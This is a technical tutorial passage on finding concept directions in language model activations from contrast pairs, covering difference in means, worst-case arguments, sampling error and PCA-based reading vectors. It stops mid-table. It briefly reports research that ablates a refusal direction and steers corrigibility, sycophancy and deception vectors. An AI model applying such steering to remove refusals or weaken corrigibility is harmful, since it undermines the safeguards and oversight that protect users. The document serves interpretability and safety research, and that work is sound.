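# Extracting concept directions from contrasting prompts in language model activations

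## Activations, directions and contrast pairs

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as truth, positive sentiment or refusal. Researchers usually find one by running the model on texts that differ in the concept, recording its activations (the numbers it computes internally) on each text, and computing a single vector from how those activations differ. They then use the vector to detect the concept in new text, or shift the model's activations along it to see how the output changes. This field is called representation engineering or activation steering. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and divides the work into the same two steps, reading and control.

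### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). After the final layer, it converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately.

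*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass on their results through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer takes a linear projection of this vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

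An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and token position. We write $h_{\ell,t}(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ while the model processes the text $x$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. A twenty-token prompt in a forty-layer model gives 800 activations, so we have to choose which to use. Most methods use one layer and one position, often the last token, because attention can carry information there from all the earlier tokens.

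The additive structure also explains why people look for meaningful directions rather than single meaningful coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Individual coordinates therefore have no special status, while a direction keeps its role in the model because it rotates with everything else.

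### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

The idea that directions can represent concepts is older than transformers. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that a grammatical or semantic relation corresponds to a roughly constant offset between word vectors in an earlier kind of language model. For example, subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "Queen". With this method, they correctly answered almost 40% of their syntactic analogy questions.

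The famous "King" example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search for the nearest word leaves out the words in the question, as *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) mentions. Without that exclusion, the nearest word is usually one of the inputs, most often the starting word, which here is "King". *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) raises another problem, which is that country names might sit in one region of the space and capitals in another. Every country-to-capital offset would then point roughly the same way, including the offset from France to Beijing, and the shared direction would not show which capital belongs to which country. The paper therefore compares the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs. In several popular sets of word vectors, the true offsets were more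 parallel than the shuffled ones, which is decent evidence that the vectors do encode relations as directions. The same problem applies to everything below, because subtracting the average of one group of vectors from the average of another always gives some vector, whether or not each member of the first group differs from its partner in a consistent way.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from word vectors to the activations of whole networks. It holds that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space, so that how far an activation extends along a concept's direction corresponds to how much of the concept is present. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which all features are represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version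 has counterexamples. GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year on circles, and a circle needs two dimensions. No experiment could refute the weak version, because any feature found to be nonlinear could be counted as one of the exceptions it allows.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Their best example is a small model trained only on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers on its activations could tell whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy, but they could tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy. So whether the board counts as "linearly represented" depended on how the researchers described it.

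A space with a few thousand coordinates can represent more than a few thousand concepts, because their directions can overlap a little. If the directions had to be exactly perpendicular, there could be no more of them than coordinates. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to recover each one. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a push along one direction also moves the activation slightly along others.

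The hypothesis has good support for particular concepts in particular models, but it has not been established in general. Someone who extracts a "truth direction" is assuming that the hypothesis holds for truth, and needs to test that assumption.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts meant to differ only in the concept under study. Three kinds come up again and again:

| Kind of pair | One member | The other member |
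| --- | --- | --- |
| A true and a false statement | Madrid is the capital of Spain. | Madrid is the capital of Norway. |
| One question with two opposed answers | Are cats mammals? Yes | Are cats mammals? No |
| One request under two opposed instructions | Answer honestly. Did you finish the report? | Answer dishonestly. Did you finish the report? |

The cat question comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). The last kind follows a design from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which places the same reply after both versions of the prompt and records activations along the reply. The two texts are therefore identical at the recorded positions and differ only in the earlier instruction.

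Pairing is meant to remove nuisance features. An activation reflects a text's topic, length, names and grammar as well as the concept being studied. If the true statements were about cities and the false ones about chemistry, comparing the two groups would produce a direction for chemistry. The two texts in a pair share a topic and most of their wording, so subtracting one activation from the other largely removes the effect of these features.

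Other features nearly always change along with the concept, and these remain in the difference too. The two cat texts differ in which one is true, but also in whether the last word is "Yes" or "No". To remove the effect of the answer word, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others, so the variation in truth remains. If they had grouped the texts by truth instead, the subtraction would have removed the difference in truth. Even after this step, the most prominent remaining difference may be something other than knowledge, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes.

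Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) ran into a similar problem with multiple-choice questions in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The two texts in each of their pairs contain the same question and two options, and differ only in whether they end with the letter A or B. When they plotted the activations at that letter, the points always separated by letter. With a good dataset the points also separated by behaviour, but only from about a third of the way up the model. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the split by behaviour was absent at layer 9 and clear at layer 10. If the answer that shows the behaviour is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, the effect of the letter cancels in the average.

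### Notation

Fix a layer and a token position, and take $n$ contrast pairs. Let $a_i^+$ be the activation on the member of pair $i$ that has the concept and $a_i^-$ the activation on the member that lacks it. Then:

- The paired difference is $d_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$.
- The class means are $\mu_+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i^+$ and $\mu_- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i^-$, and their difference is $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i$.
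- The within-class covariance is $\Sigma = \frac{1}{2}(\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_-)$, where $\Sigma_\pm = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i^\pm - \mu_\pm)(a_i^\pm - \mu_\pm)^\top$.
- The covariance of the paired differences is $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i - \delta)(d_i - \delta)^\top$.

Both covariances are $d \times d$ matrices. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top \Sigma v$ is the variance along $v$ among examples with the same label, and $v^\top C v$ is the variance along $v$ of the positive-minus-negative difference across pairs.

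A little algebra shows what pairing buys. Let $K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i^+ - \mu_+)(a_i^- - \mu_-)^\top$, which measures how far the two members of a pair vary together. Then

$$C = 2\Sigma - K - K^\top.$$

Suppose topic shifts both members of a pair by the same vector and varies independently of everything else. Topic variation then contributes equally to $\Sigma$ and $K$, so it cancels in $C$. If you match positives with negatives at random, $K$ is close to zero and $C$ is about $2\Sigma$, which still includes all the topic variation. But $\delta$ is the same either way, because the average difference does not depend on how the prompts are matched. Good pairs help $\delta$ by ensuring that the two groups contain the same topics in the same proportions. The same worry arose with France and Beijing, since shuffling the capitals would not change the average offset.

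### Reading, steering and ablation

Here, $v$ is a concept direction found by any method, and $h$ is an activation on new text. Researchers use $v$ in three ways.

We read a concept from an activation $h$ by projecting $h$ onto the concept's direction $v$. The score $v^\top h$ measures how far the activation extends along that direction, and a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no answer about whether the concept is present.

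Steering is addition. While the model runs, one replaces $h$ by

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept.

Ablation is removal. One replaces $h$ by

$$h' = h - \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v,$$

after which $v^\top h' = 0$ and the score carries no information about the text.

In two dimensions, with $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, reading gives 3, steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$, and ablation gives $(0, 4)$.

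Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the text, while ablation removes only the activation's existing component along $v$, which may be large or nearly zero. The length of $v$ affects steering but not ablation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find both uses in a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. That study added a difference-in-means vector at its full length, rescaled the same vector to length one before removing it, and reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both operations are valid, but they test somewhat different claims. When steering, Panickssery and colleagues saw the quality of the generated text fall at large multipliers, and kept to a modest range.

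### Where the methods come from

Burns and colleagues wanted to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations alone, without labels and without trusting what the model outputs. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from the question-and-answer pairs above, with $x^+$ the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text. After the subtraction of means, it fits a linear function followed by a sigmoid that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, and it chooses the function that minimises

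$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

on average over the pairs. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Across ten datasets the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a classifier with access to the labels. It also held up when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt: one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search stayed above 80%. The clever loss may matter less than it seems. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) points to evidence that the contrast pairs, together with standard unsupervised learning, do much of the work.

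In 2023, researchers' interest shifted from detecting concepts to changing behaviour. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it to the residual stream while the model processed another prompt. They called this activation addition. With the love vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A similar vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without it. Zou and colleagues then named the field representation engineering and proposed a general method, linear artificial tomography, which they applied to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and many other concepts. Panickssery and colleagues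 (often cited as Rimsky et al.) averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs instead of using one, and called the result contrastive activation addition. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding their corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But at the same layer, the probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 both when they added the sycophancy vector (to 0.60) and when they subtracted it (to 0.56).

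From one set of contrast pairs, a researcher can compute the difference in means, the first principal component of the paired differences, or the weights of a classifier. Each is a list of $d$ numbers, and researchers may report any of them as "the" direction for the concept. Zou and colleagues warned that a direction good for reading might be no good for control. For any such vector, it therefore helps to ask both which direction the method found, given the prompts, layer and position used, and what effect adding or removing that direction has.

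## Difference in means

The difference in means, $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, is the simplest concept direction to compute. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established way to build a steering vector. Its length is in the same units as the activations, so one can add it to an activation without choosing a scale first.

With matched pairs, $\delta$ is also the mean of the paired differences $d_i$. Averaging each class separately also works without pairs, and the two classes can then differ in size. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut for such data, which is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour. If a fraction $p$ of the dataset shows the behaviour, the overall mean is $p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-$, so the shortcut gives $(1-p)\delta$, which has the same direction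 as $\delta$ but is shorter.

The following example has four pairs in two dimensions. The first coordinate mostly tracks the concept, and the second mostly tracks topic.

| Pair | Positive $a_i^+$ | Negative $a_i^-$ | Difference $d_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 6) | (0, 5) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 8) | (1, 8) | (2, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Mean | (3, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |

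So $\delta = (2, 1)$ whichever way we compute it, and $|\delta|^2 = 5$. The differences have a variance of 0.5 in each coordinate, so their total variance, the trace of $C$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), is 1.

### The best constant shift

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that $\delta$ is optimal in a particular sense. Suppose we have to add the same vector $v$ to every negative activation $h_-$, and we want each one to land as close as possible to its positive partner $h_+$. We measure the error by the expected squared distance

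$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,|h_+ - h_- - v|^2.$$

The theorem is that $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$ minimises $L$ for any joint distribution of the pairs, as long as the expectations are finite.

To prove it, write $D = h_+ - h_-$, which has mean $\delta$, and split $D - v$ into $(D - \delta) + (\delta - v)$. When we square this and take the expectation, the cross term is $2(\delta - v)^\top \mathbb{E}[D - \delta]$, which is zero. That leaves

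$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,|D - \delta|^2 + |\delta - v|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(C) + |\delta - v|^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $v$, and the second is zero exactly when $v = \delta$.

In the example, the loss is 6 with no steering and 1 with $v = \delta$. If we decided that the second coordinate reflected only the topic and used $v = (2, 0)$, the loss would be 2.

This is the familiar fact that the mean minimises squared error, and it holds even if the error weights some directions in activation space more heavily than others, as long as it stays quadratic. But the loss rises slowly near the optimum. A direction at an angle $\theta$ to $\delta$, with the best choice of multiplier, gives a loss of $\operatorname{tr}(C) + |\delta|^2\sin^2\theta$. A direction that is 30 degrees off therefore still gets three quarters of the possible improvement, and the theorem gives little reason to expect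 a direction close to $\delta$ to steer much worse.

The larger gap is that a steered activation can move closer to its partner without making the model's output more like the partner's, because the later layers are nonlinear. The theorem also describes only an average over pairs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that difference-in-means vectors shifted the model's answers in the intended direction on average, but shifted 29–43% of individual samples the opposite way, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. Finally, the objective covers only negative activations, whereas people usually add the vector to all activations. Im and Li's steering tests mostly favoured $\delta$, but they found that it often hurt on examples where the model already preferred the desired answer.

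### Belrose's worst-case argument

Im and Li's theorem assumes that the labels describe the right concept. Belrose (2023), in a post on EleutherAI's blog, gave an argument for $\delta$ that allows for wrong labels. For example, labels for truth might contain human misconceptions, or the model might use another concept that only correlates with truth. We would still like to push the model's own concept in the intended direction, even without knowing exactly what it is.

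The argument has three premises:

1. The model's concept is a linear score, $\eta(h) = \beta^\top h + b$, where $\beta$ and $b$ are unknown.
2. This score predicts our labels better than any constant guess does. Belrose calls such a score admissible. The loss that measures "better" has to be convex, and it must never increase when a positive example's score rises or a negative example's score falls. Cross-entropy and hinge loss both qualify.
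3. We edit an activation by adding a positive multiple of a unit vector $u$, which changes the score by that multiple of $\beta^\top u$.

The first two premises imply that $\beta^\top\delta > 0$. Suppose instead that $\beta^\top\delta \le 0$, so that positives score no higher than negatives on average. Because the loss is convex, replacing each example's score with the average for its class can't raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't raise it either, because the positives' score rises or stays the same and the negatives' score falls or stays the same. Every example now has the same score, so the original score was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the second premise.

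Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta^\top\delta > 0$ gives an admissible score if we rescale $\beta$ and choose $b$ suitably. So all we know about the direction of $\beta$ is that it lies on the positive side of the plane perpendicular to $\delta$.

This determines $u$. Setting $u = \delta/|\delta|$ ensures that no admissible $\beta$ has $\beta^\top u < 0$. For any other direction, some admissible $\beta$ does, and the edit then lowers the model's score for the concept. In the example, someone might steer along $(1, 0)$ to avoid the topic coordinate. But the model's score could have $\beta = (-1, 3)$, up to scale. Then $\beta^\top\delta = 1$, so the score can be admissible, but steering along $(1, 0)$ lowers it and steering along $\delta$ raises it.

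The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size. An admissible $\beta$ can be almost perpendicular to $\delta$, and then pushing along $\delta$ has almost no effect. If $\beta$ were known, steering along it would work better. The first premise is also strong, because a model might not use a concept through a single linear score at the layer we edit.

A similar argument applies to removing a concept. If the two class means are equal, then $\delta = 0$ and no linear score is admissible, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. A later post by EleutherAI extends the worst-case result to this kind of concept removal.

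### Everything that differs on average

The worst-case argument works for every admissible score at once, including the ones we don't want. For any linear feature $w^\top h$,

$$w^\top \delta = \text{mean of } w^\top h \text{ over positives} - \text{mean of } w^\top h \text{ over negatives}.$$

Steering along $\delta$ therefore moves every linear feature in proportion to the difference between its averages in the two classes. Features with the same average in both classes cancel out, even if they vary a lot. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, a truth vector will also have a length component. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a variant of the mean shift had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction when about 90% of examples came from one cluster of topics.

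The method also doesn't account for how much each feature varies within a class. As a result, $\delta$ is not always the direction that best separates the classes, although *Selective Steering* describes it as the direction that "maximally separates the two classes". In the example, the class means are 2.0 within-class standard deviations apart along $\delta$ but 2.8 apart along $(1, 0)$, because the second coordinate adds more noise than signal.

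Errors in the data also affect the average. Suppose the labels are swapped in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. Those pairs contribute $-\delta$ on average, so the expected result is $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\delta$, which is shorter than $\delta$ but points the same way as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. If that fraction of the pairs instead contrasts a different behaviour, with mean difference $\delta'$, the expected result is $(1-\varepsilon)\delta + \varepsilon\delta'$, which is rotated towards $\delta'$.

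Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) saw both patterns in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* when they corrupted sets of 800 training pairs. Swapped labels made the vector much shorter but barely changed its direction. With the steering multiplier held fixed, performance dropped noticeably once more than about 20% of labels were wrong, but choosing a new multiplier should repair most of that. Pairs from another behaviour did change the vector's direction, and steering with it then affected that behaviour too. They could undo much of the damage by using a robust mean, which gives less weight to points far from the centre, instead of the ordinary one. This worked less consistently when the two behaviours' uncorrupted vectors were similar.

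Accidental label errors can far exceed 20%. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports that about 72% of the original pairs for the concept of exfiltration (unauthorised data transfer) had inverted labels. By the formula above, the expected vector is $-0.44\,\delta$, which points backwards and has less than half the correct length. Henry compares directions by the absolute value of their cosine, which can't distinguish a backwards vector from a correct one. He recomputed the direction after fixing the labels.

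### Sampling error

Even with clean data, a different set of pairs would have given a somewhat different vector. If the $n$ pairs are independent draws from a large population, the estimate is $\hat\delta = \delta + e$, where $\delta$ now denotes the population mean of the paired difference. The error $e$ has mean zero and expected squared length $\operatorname{tr}(C)/n$, where $C$ is now the population covariance of the paired difference.

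Take a second estimate $\hat\delta'$ from $n$ fresh pairs. The two errors are independent, so they drop out of the expected dot product, but each one adds to the length of its own vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\delta^\top\hat\delta'] = |\delta|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\hat\delta|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,|\hat\delta'|^2 = |\delta|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C)}{n}.$$

The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, these quantities stay close to their expected values, and we get

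$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat\delta, \hat\delta')] \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{|\delta|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(C)/n} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n}, \qquad c = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C)}{|\delta|^2}.$$

The constant $c$ is the ratio of the variation between pairs to the squared length of the average difference. If two estimates each use $c$ pairs, the cosine between them is one half. The cosine between one estimate and the true $\delta$ is higher, about $1/\sqrt{1 + c/n}$ for $n$ pairs, because only one of the two vectors is noisy.

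Matching the prompts reduces the number of examples we need. The four pairs in the example have $c = 1/5 = 0.2$. If we paired positives and negatives at random, $C$ would be about $2\Sigma$, whose trace here is 13 instead of 1. That gives $c = 2.6$, so we would need thirteen times as many examples for the same precision. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a fixed set of concept examples and $N$ random negatives. In that case, the total variance of the vector is the trace of the negatives' covariance divided by $N$.

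Henry fitted the curve $1/(1 + c/n)$ to measured agreement and found a median $c$ of about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. At $n = 1$, the curve predicts a cosine between vectors from two different pairs of about 0.23 in GPT-2 and 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B. So on data like Henry's, a vector computed from a single pair in Gemma-2-2B would be almost entirely noise. But single-word pairs such as "Love" and "Hate" may behave quite differently from Henry's paragraph-length passages.

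### The split-half check

We can measure this noise without collecting new data. We randomly split the pairs into two halves, keeping each pair together, then compute a difference in means from each half and take the cosine between the two. Averaging over several random splits gives a steadier estimate. The example's four pairs can be split in three ways, with cosines of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.83. Their average is 0.94, compared with 0.91 from the formula with $n = 2$.

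Henry ran the check on 17 concepts, with 250 pairs for nearly all of them. In seven models from six families, the average agreement ranged from 0.966 to 0.975, with a mean of 0.970. In Gemma-2-2B it was 0.760. With $n$ set to 125, the number of pairs in each half, the fitted values of $c$ predict 0.974 for GPT-2 and 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B, both fairly close to the measured values. A separate pilot put Gemma's $c$ at about 81, which would predict 0.61, so I trust the order of magnitude of $c$ more than its exact value.

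Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of pairs needed for a given agreement $r$:

$$n = \frac{c\,r}{1 - r}.$$

For $r = 0.95$ this is $19c$, or about 63 pairs for GPT-2 and 930 for Gemma-2-2B. For the slowest concepts in Gemma-2-2B, including deception and agency, Henry projects 1,272 to 1,486 pairs. These numbers are extrapolations from the fitted curve, and nobody has yet confirmed them by running the method with that many pairs.

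The vector used in practice comes from all the pairs, so it is more accurate than a vector from half of them. If the vectors from the two halves have cosine $r$, vectors from two full-size sets should have a cosine of about $2r/(1+r)$. For Gemma-2-2B, $r$ is 0.76, so the full-size cosine should be about 0.86, and the cosine between the full-set vector and the true $\delta$ would be about 0.93.

The halves must not share any pairs, because shared pairs raise the agreement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors from small samples with a 500-pair reference on 36 datasets. On most datasets the cosine was above 0.9 by 100 pairs, but the small samples seem to come from the same 500 pairs. By the algebra above, if the reference contains the sample, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to $c \approx 31$, and two independent 100-pair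 vectors would then have a cosine of only 0.76.

A model can represent a concept strongly even when agreement is low. In Gemma-2-2B, a classifier trained on one half of Henry's pairs separated the other half with an AUC of 0.89–0.999 (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one), but 125 pairs were too few to estimate the mean difference precisely. This imprecision also affects ablation. Removing the estimated direction left the AUC at about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2. Gemma's AUC may have stayed high partly because an estimate from one half of its pairs has a cosine of only about 0.87 with the true $\delta$, so removing it leaves about half of $\delta$'s length.

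Henry advises running the check before using the method on a new model, and adding pairs if the agreement is low. But the check detects only noise. If every positive text is longer than its partner, both halves will contain the same length difference, and the check will miss it. Henry's pairs for moral valence, for example, mostly contrast morally good passages with bad ones, although the negatives were supposed to be neutral. The resulting direction is stable, but it represents good versus bad rather than whether a text has moral content.

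## Principal components of paired differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It first centres the data by subtracting the average vector from every vector. It then computes the covariance matrix $M$ and finds the unit vector $v$ that maximises the variance $v^\top M v$. This $v$, the first principal component, is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue. PCA needs no labels, but it doesn't determine the sign of $v$, because $v$ and $-v$ give the same variance. Using PCA to find a concept direction assumes that the concept varies more than anything else in the data. This assumption is more likely to hold for differences between paired activations, because subtraction removes much of what the two texts share.

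### The LAT recipe

Linear artificial tomography (LAT), the recipe of Zou and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. Put each text into a template that asks the model about the concept, for example how much truthfulness an answer contains.
2. Run the model and record an activation for each text at a given layer, by default at the last token.
3. Arrange the texts in pairs, typically between 5 and 128 of them. Subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and rescale every difference to length one.
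4. Run PCA on the differences and keep the first component, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector.
5. Use labels to fix the sign. If positive examples mostly score lower than negative ones, reverse the vector.
6. Do this at every layer, and use labelled examples to choose the layer that works best.

One experiment with LAT used 25 labelled examples to choose both the vector's sign and the layer. LAT is therefore unsupervised in the sense that labels don't affect the line the vector lies along at a given layer, but it still needs a few labels.

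The rescaling in step 3 stops a few pairs whose two activations are far apart from dominating the result. If the rescaled differences average to zero, the first component is the direction with the largest average squared cosine similarity with the differences.

LAT has one version for concepts, such as truth, utility or probability, and another for functions. In the concept version, the two members of a pair are different texts in the same template. The pairs don't have to be labeled by which text has more of the concept. The texts can also differ in topic, length and wording, and subtracting their activations doesn't remove the effects of those differences.

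Functions are things the model does, such as lying or seeking power. A pair then consists of one text under two opposed instructions, like the honesty example in the first section. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they know which activation is which. The input to PCA is

$$(-1)^i\,(a_i^+ - a_i^-).$$

The factor $(-1)^i$ reverses every other difference. This scrambles an order that the researchers already knew, but without the factor PCA can miss the concept completely.

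### Sign flips and centring

Leave the rescaling aside for now, and let $f_i = s_i d_i$, where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Because $s_i^2 = 1$, the signs drop out of the average outer product:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i f_i^\top = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top = C + \delta\delta^\top.$$

PCA also centres the data, which subtracts $mm^\top$, where $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i d_i$ is the average of the flipped differences. If about half the signs are negative and the signs are unrelated to the content of the pairs, then $m$ is close to zero and the centred matrix is roughly $C + \delta\delta^\top$. (With independent random signs, the expected matrix is exactly $(1 - 1/n)(C + \delta\delta^\top)$, which has the same eigenvectors.) If no signs are flipped, then $m = \delta$ and centring leaves only $C$, removing the average contrast between positives and negatives, which is all that the difference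 in means uses.

Suppose the concept lies along the first axis and $\delta = (2, 0)$, so that $\delta\delta^\top = \operatorname{diag}(4, 0)$.

| Covariance of the differences, $C$ | PCA with sign flips | PCA without sign flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| diag(0.25, 1) | Analyses diag(4.25, 1) and finds the concept axis | Analyses diag(0.25, 1) and finds the other axis |
| diag(0.25, 9) | Analyses diag(4.25, 9) and finds the other axis | Analyses diag(0.25, 9) and finds the other axis |

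In the first row, the method finds the right direction with the flips and a perpendicular one without them. In the second row, flipping doesn't help because something unrelated to the concept varies too much from pair to pair.

The unflipped version fails in another way on the four pairs from the previous section. The two coordinates of their differences have equal variance and no covariance, so $C$ is half the identity matrix. Every direction then has the same variance, and the first component is undefined. Adding $\delta\delta^\top$ makes $\delta = (2, 1)$ the direction of greatest variance. In practice, reversing every other pair gives a component about two degrees away from $\delta$, because with only four pairs $m$ isn't quite zero.

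The flips matter only because PCA centres its input. Skipping the centring would also preserve $\delta$, without any flips, but standard PCA software centres automatically. The PCA class in panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, adapted from the code that Zou and colleagues released, subtracts the mean from its input and then calls a library routine that subtracts the mean again. The class doesn't flip signs, so the caller has to flip them first. If the differences are all positive minus negative, the centring removes $\delta$ without any error message.

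*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each paired difference by a random sign before running PCA. In the concept version of LAT, the random order within each pair has the same effect. Zou and colleagues mention that shuffling the pairs before subtracting increases the variance that the components capture. If shuffling here means swapping the two members of some pairs, this happens because flipping raises the total variance from $\operatorname{tr}(C)$ to about $\operatorname{tr}(C) + |\delta|^2$.

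### When the average contrast wins

If $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $C$, the flipped version finds it when $|\delta|^2$ plus the variance along $\delta$ is larger than the variance along any perpendicular direction. The constant $c = \operatorname{tr}(C)/|\delta|^2$ from the previous section indicates how hard this condition is to meet. Henry's median value for GPT-2 was about 3.3, so $|\delta|^2$ was about 30% as large as the total variance of the paired differences. A single perpendicular direction would need roughly that share of the variance to be found instead of $\delta$. For Gemma-2-2B the median was 49, and a direction with little more than 2% of the variance could be enough.

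Usually $\delta$ isn't an eigenvector of $C$, and the first component is a compromise. Call the component $w$ and its eigenvalue $\lambda$. Then $(C + \delta\delta^\top)w = \lambda w$, which we can rearrange to $(\lambda I - C)w = (\delta^\top w)\,\delta$. As long as $w$ isn't perpendicular to $\delta$ and $\lambda$ is larger than every eigenvalue of $C$,

$$w \propto (\lambda I - C)^{-1}\delta.$$

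The first component's coordinate along an eigenvector of $C$ with variance $\gamma_j$ is therefore proportional to $\delta_j/(\lambda - \gamma_j)$. A larger variance makes the denominator smaller, so the first component tilts away from $\delta$ towards the directions in which the paired differences vary most. For example, if $\delta = (2, 1)$ and $C = \operatorname{diag}(0.25, 4)$, $\delta$ is 27 degrees from the first axis and the first component is 50 degrees from it.

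This tilt is the main theoretical reason to prefer the difference in means when labels are available. If a feature differs between the members of a pair, but in a random direction each time, its differences cancel in an average but not in PCA, which squares them.

### Random and matched pairs

Zou and colleagues report that PCA on paired differences gives a better direction than their alternatives, especially when the two texts are similar apart from the concept. They also report good results with random, unlabelled pairs. But random pairing can't cause the improvement, at least before rescaling.

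To see this, pool all the activations, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and call their overall covariance $T$. The class means lie at $+\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$ from the overall mean, so

$$T = \Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta\delta^\top.$$

If we draw two activations $x$ and $x'$ independently at random and subtract them, the difference has mean zero and covariance $T + T = 2T$. Doubling a matrix doesn't change its eigenvectors, so in expectation the components are the same as those from ordinary PCA on the pooled activations. If we draw pairs without replacement from a finite set, the factor is slightly more than 2, but the eigenvectors are still the same.

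Pairing each positive with a random negative helps a little. In unlabelled random pairs, about half the pairs share a label and contribute nothing to the contrast. Avoiding such pairs gives $2\Sigma + \delta\delta^\top$, which doubles the weight of $\delta\delta^\top$ relative to $\Sigma$. Matching instead reduces the noise. As the first section showed, a good match on topic removes topic from $C$.

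The four-pair example has $\Sigma$ with variances of 0.5 for the concept coordinate and 6 for the topic coordinate, and a covariance of $-0.5$. It gives these results:

| Input to PCA | Matrix, up to scale | First component |
| --- | --- | --- |
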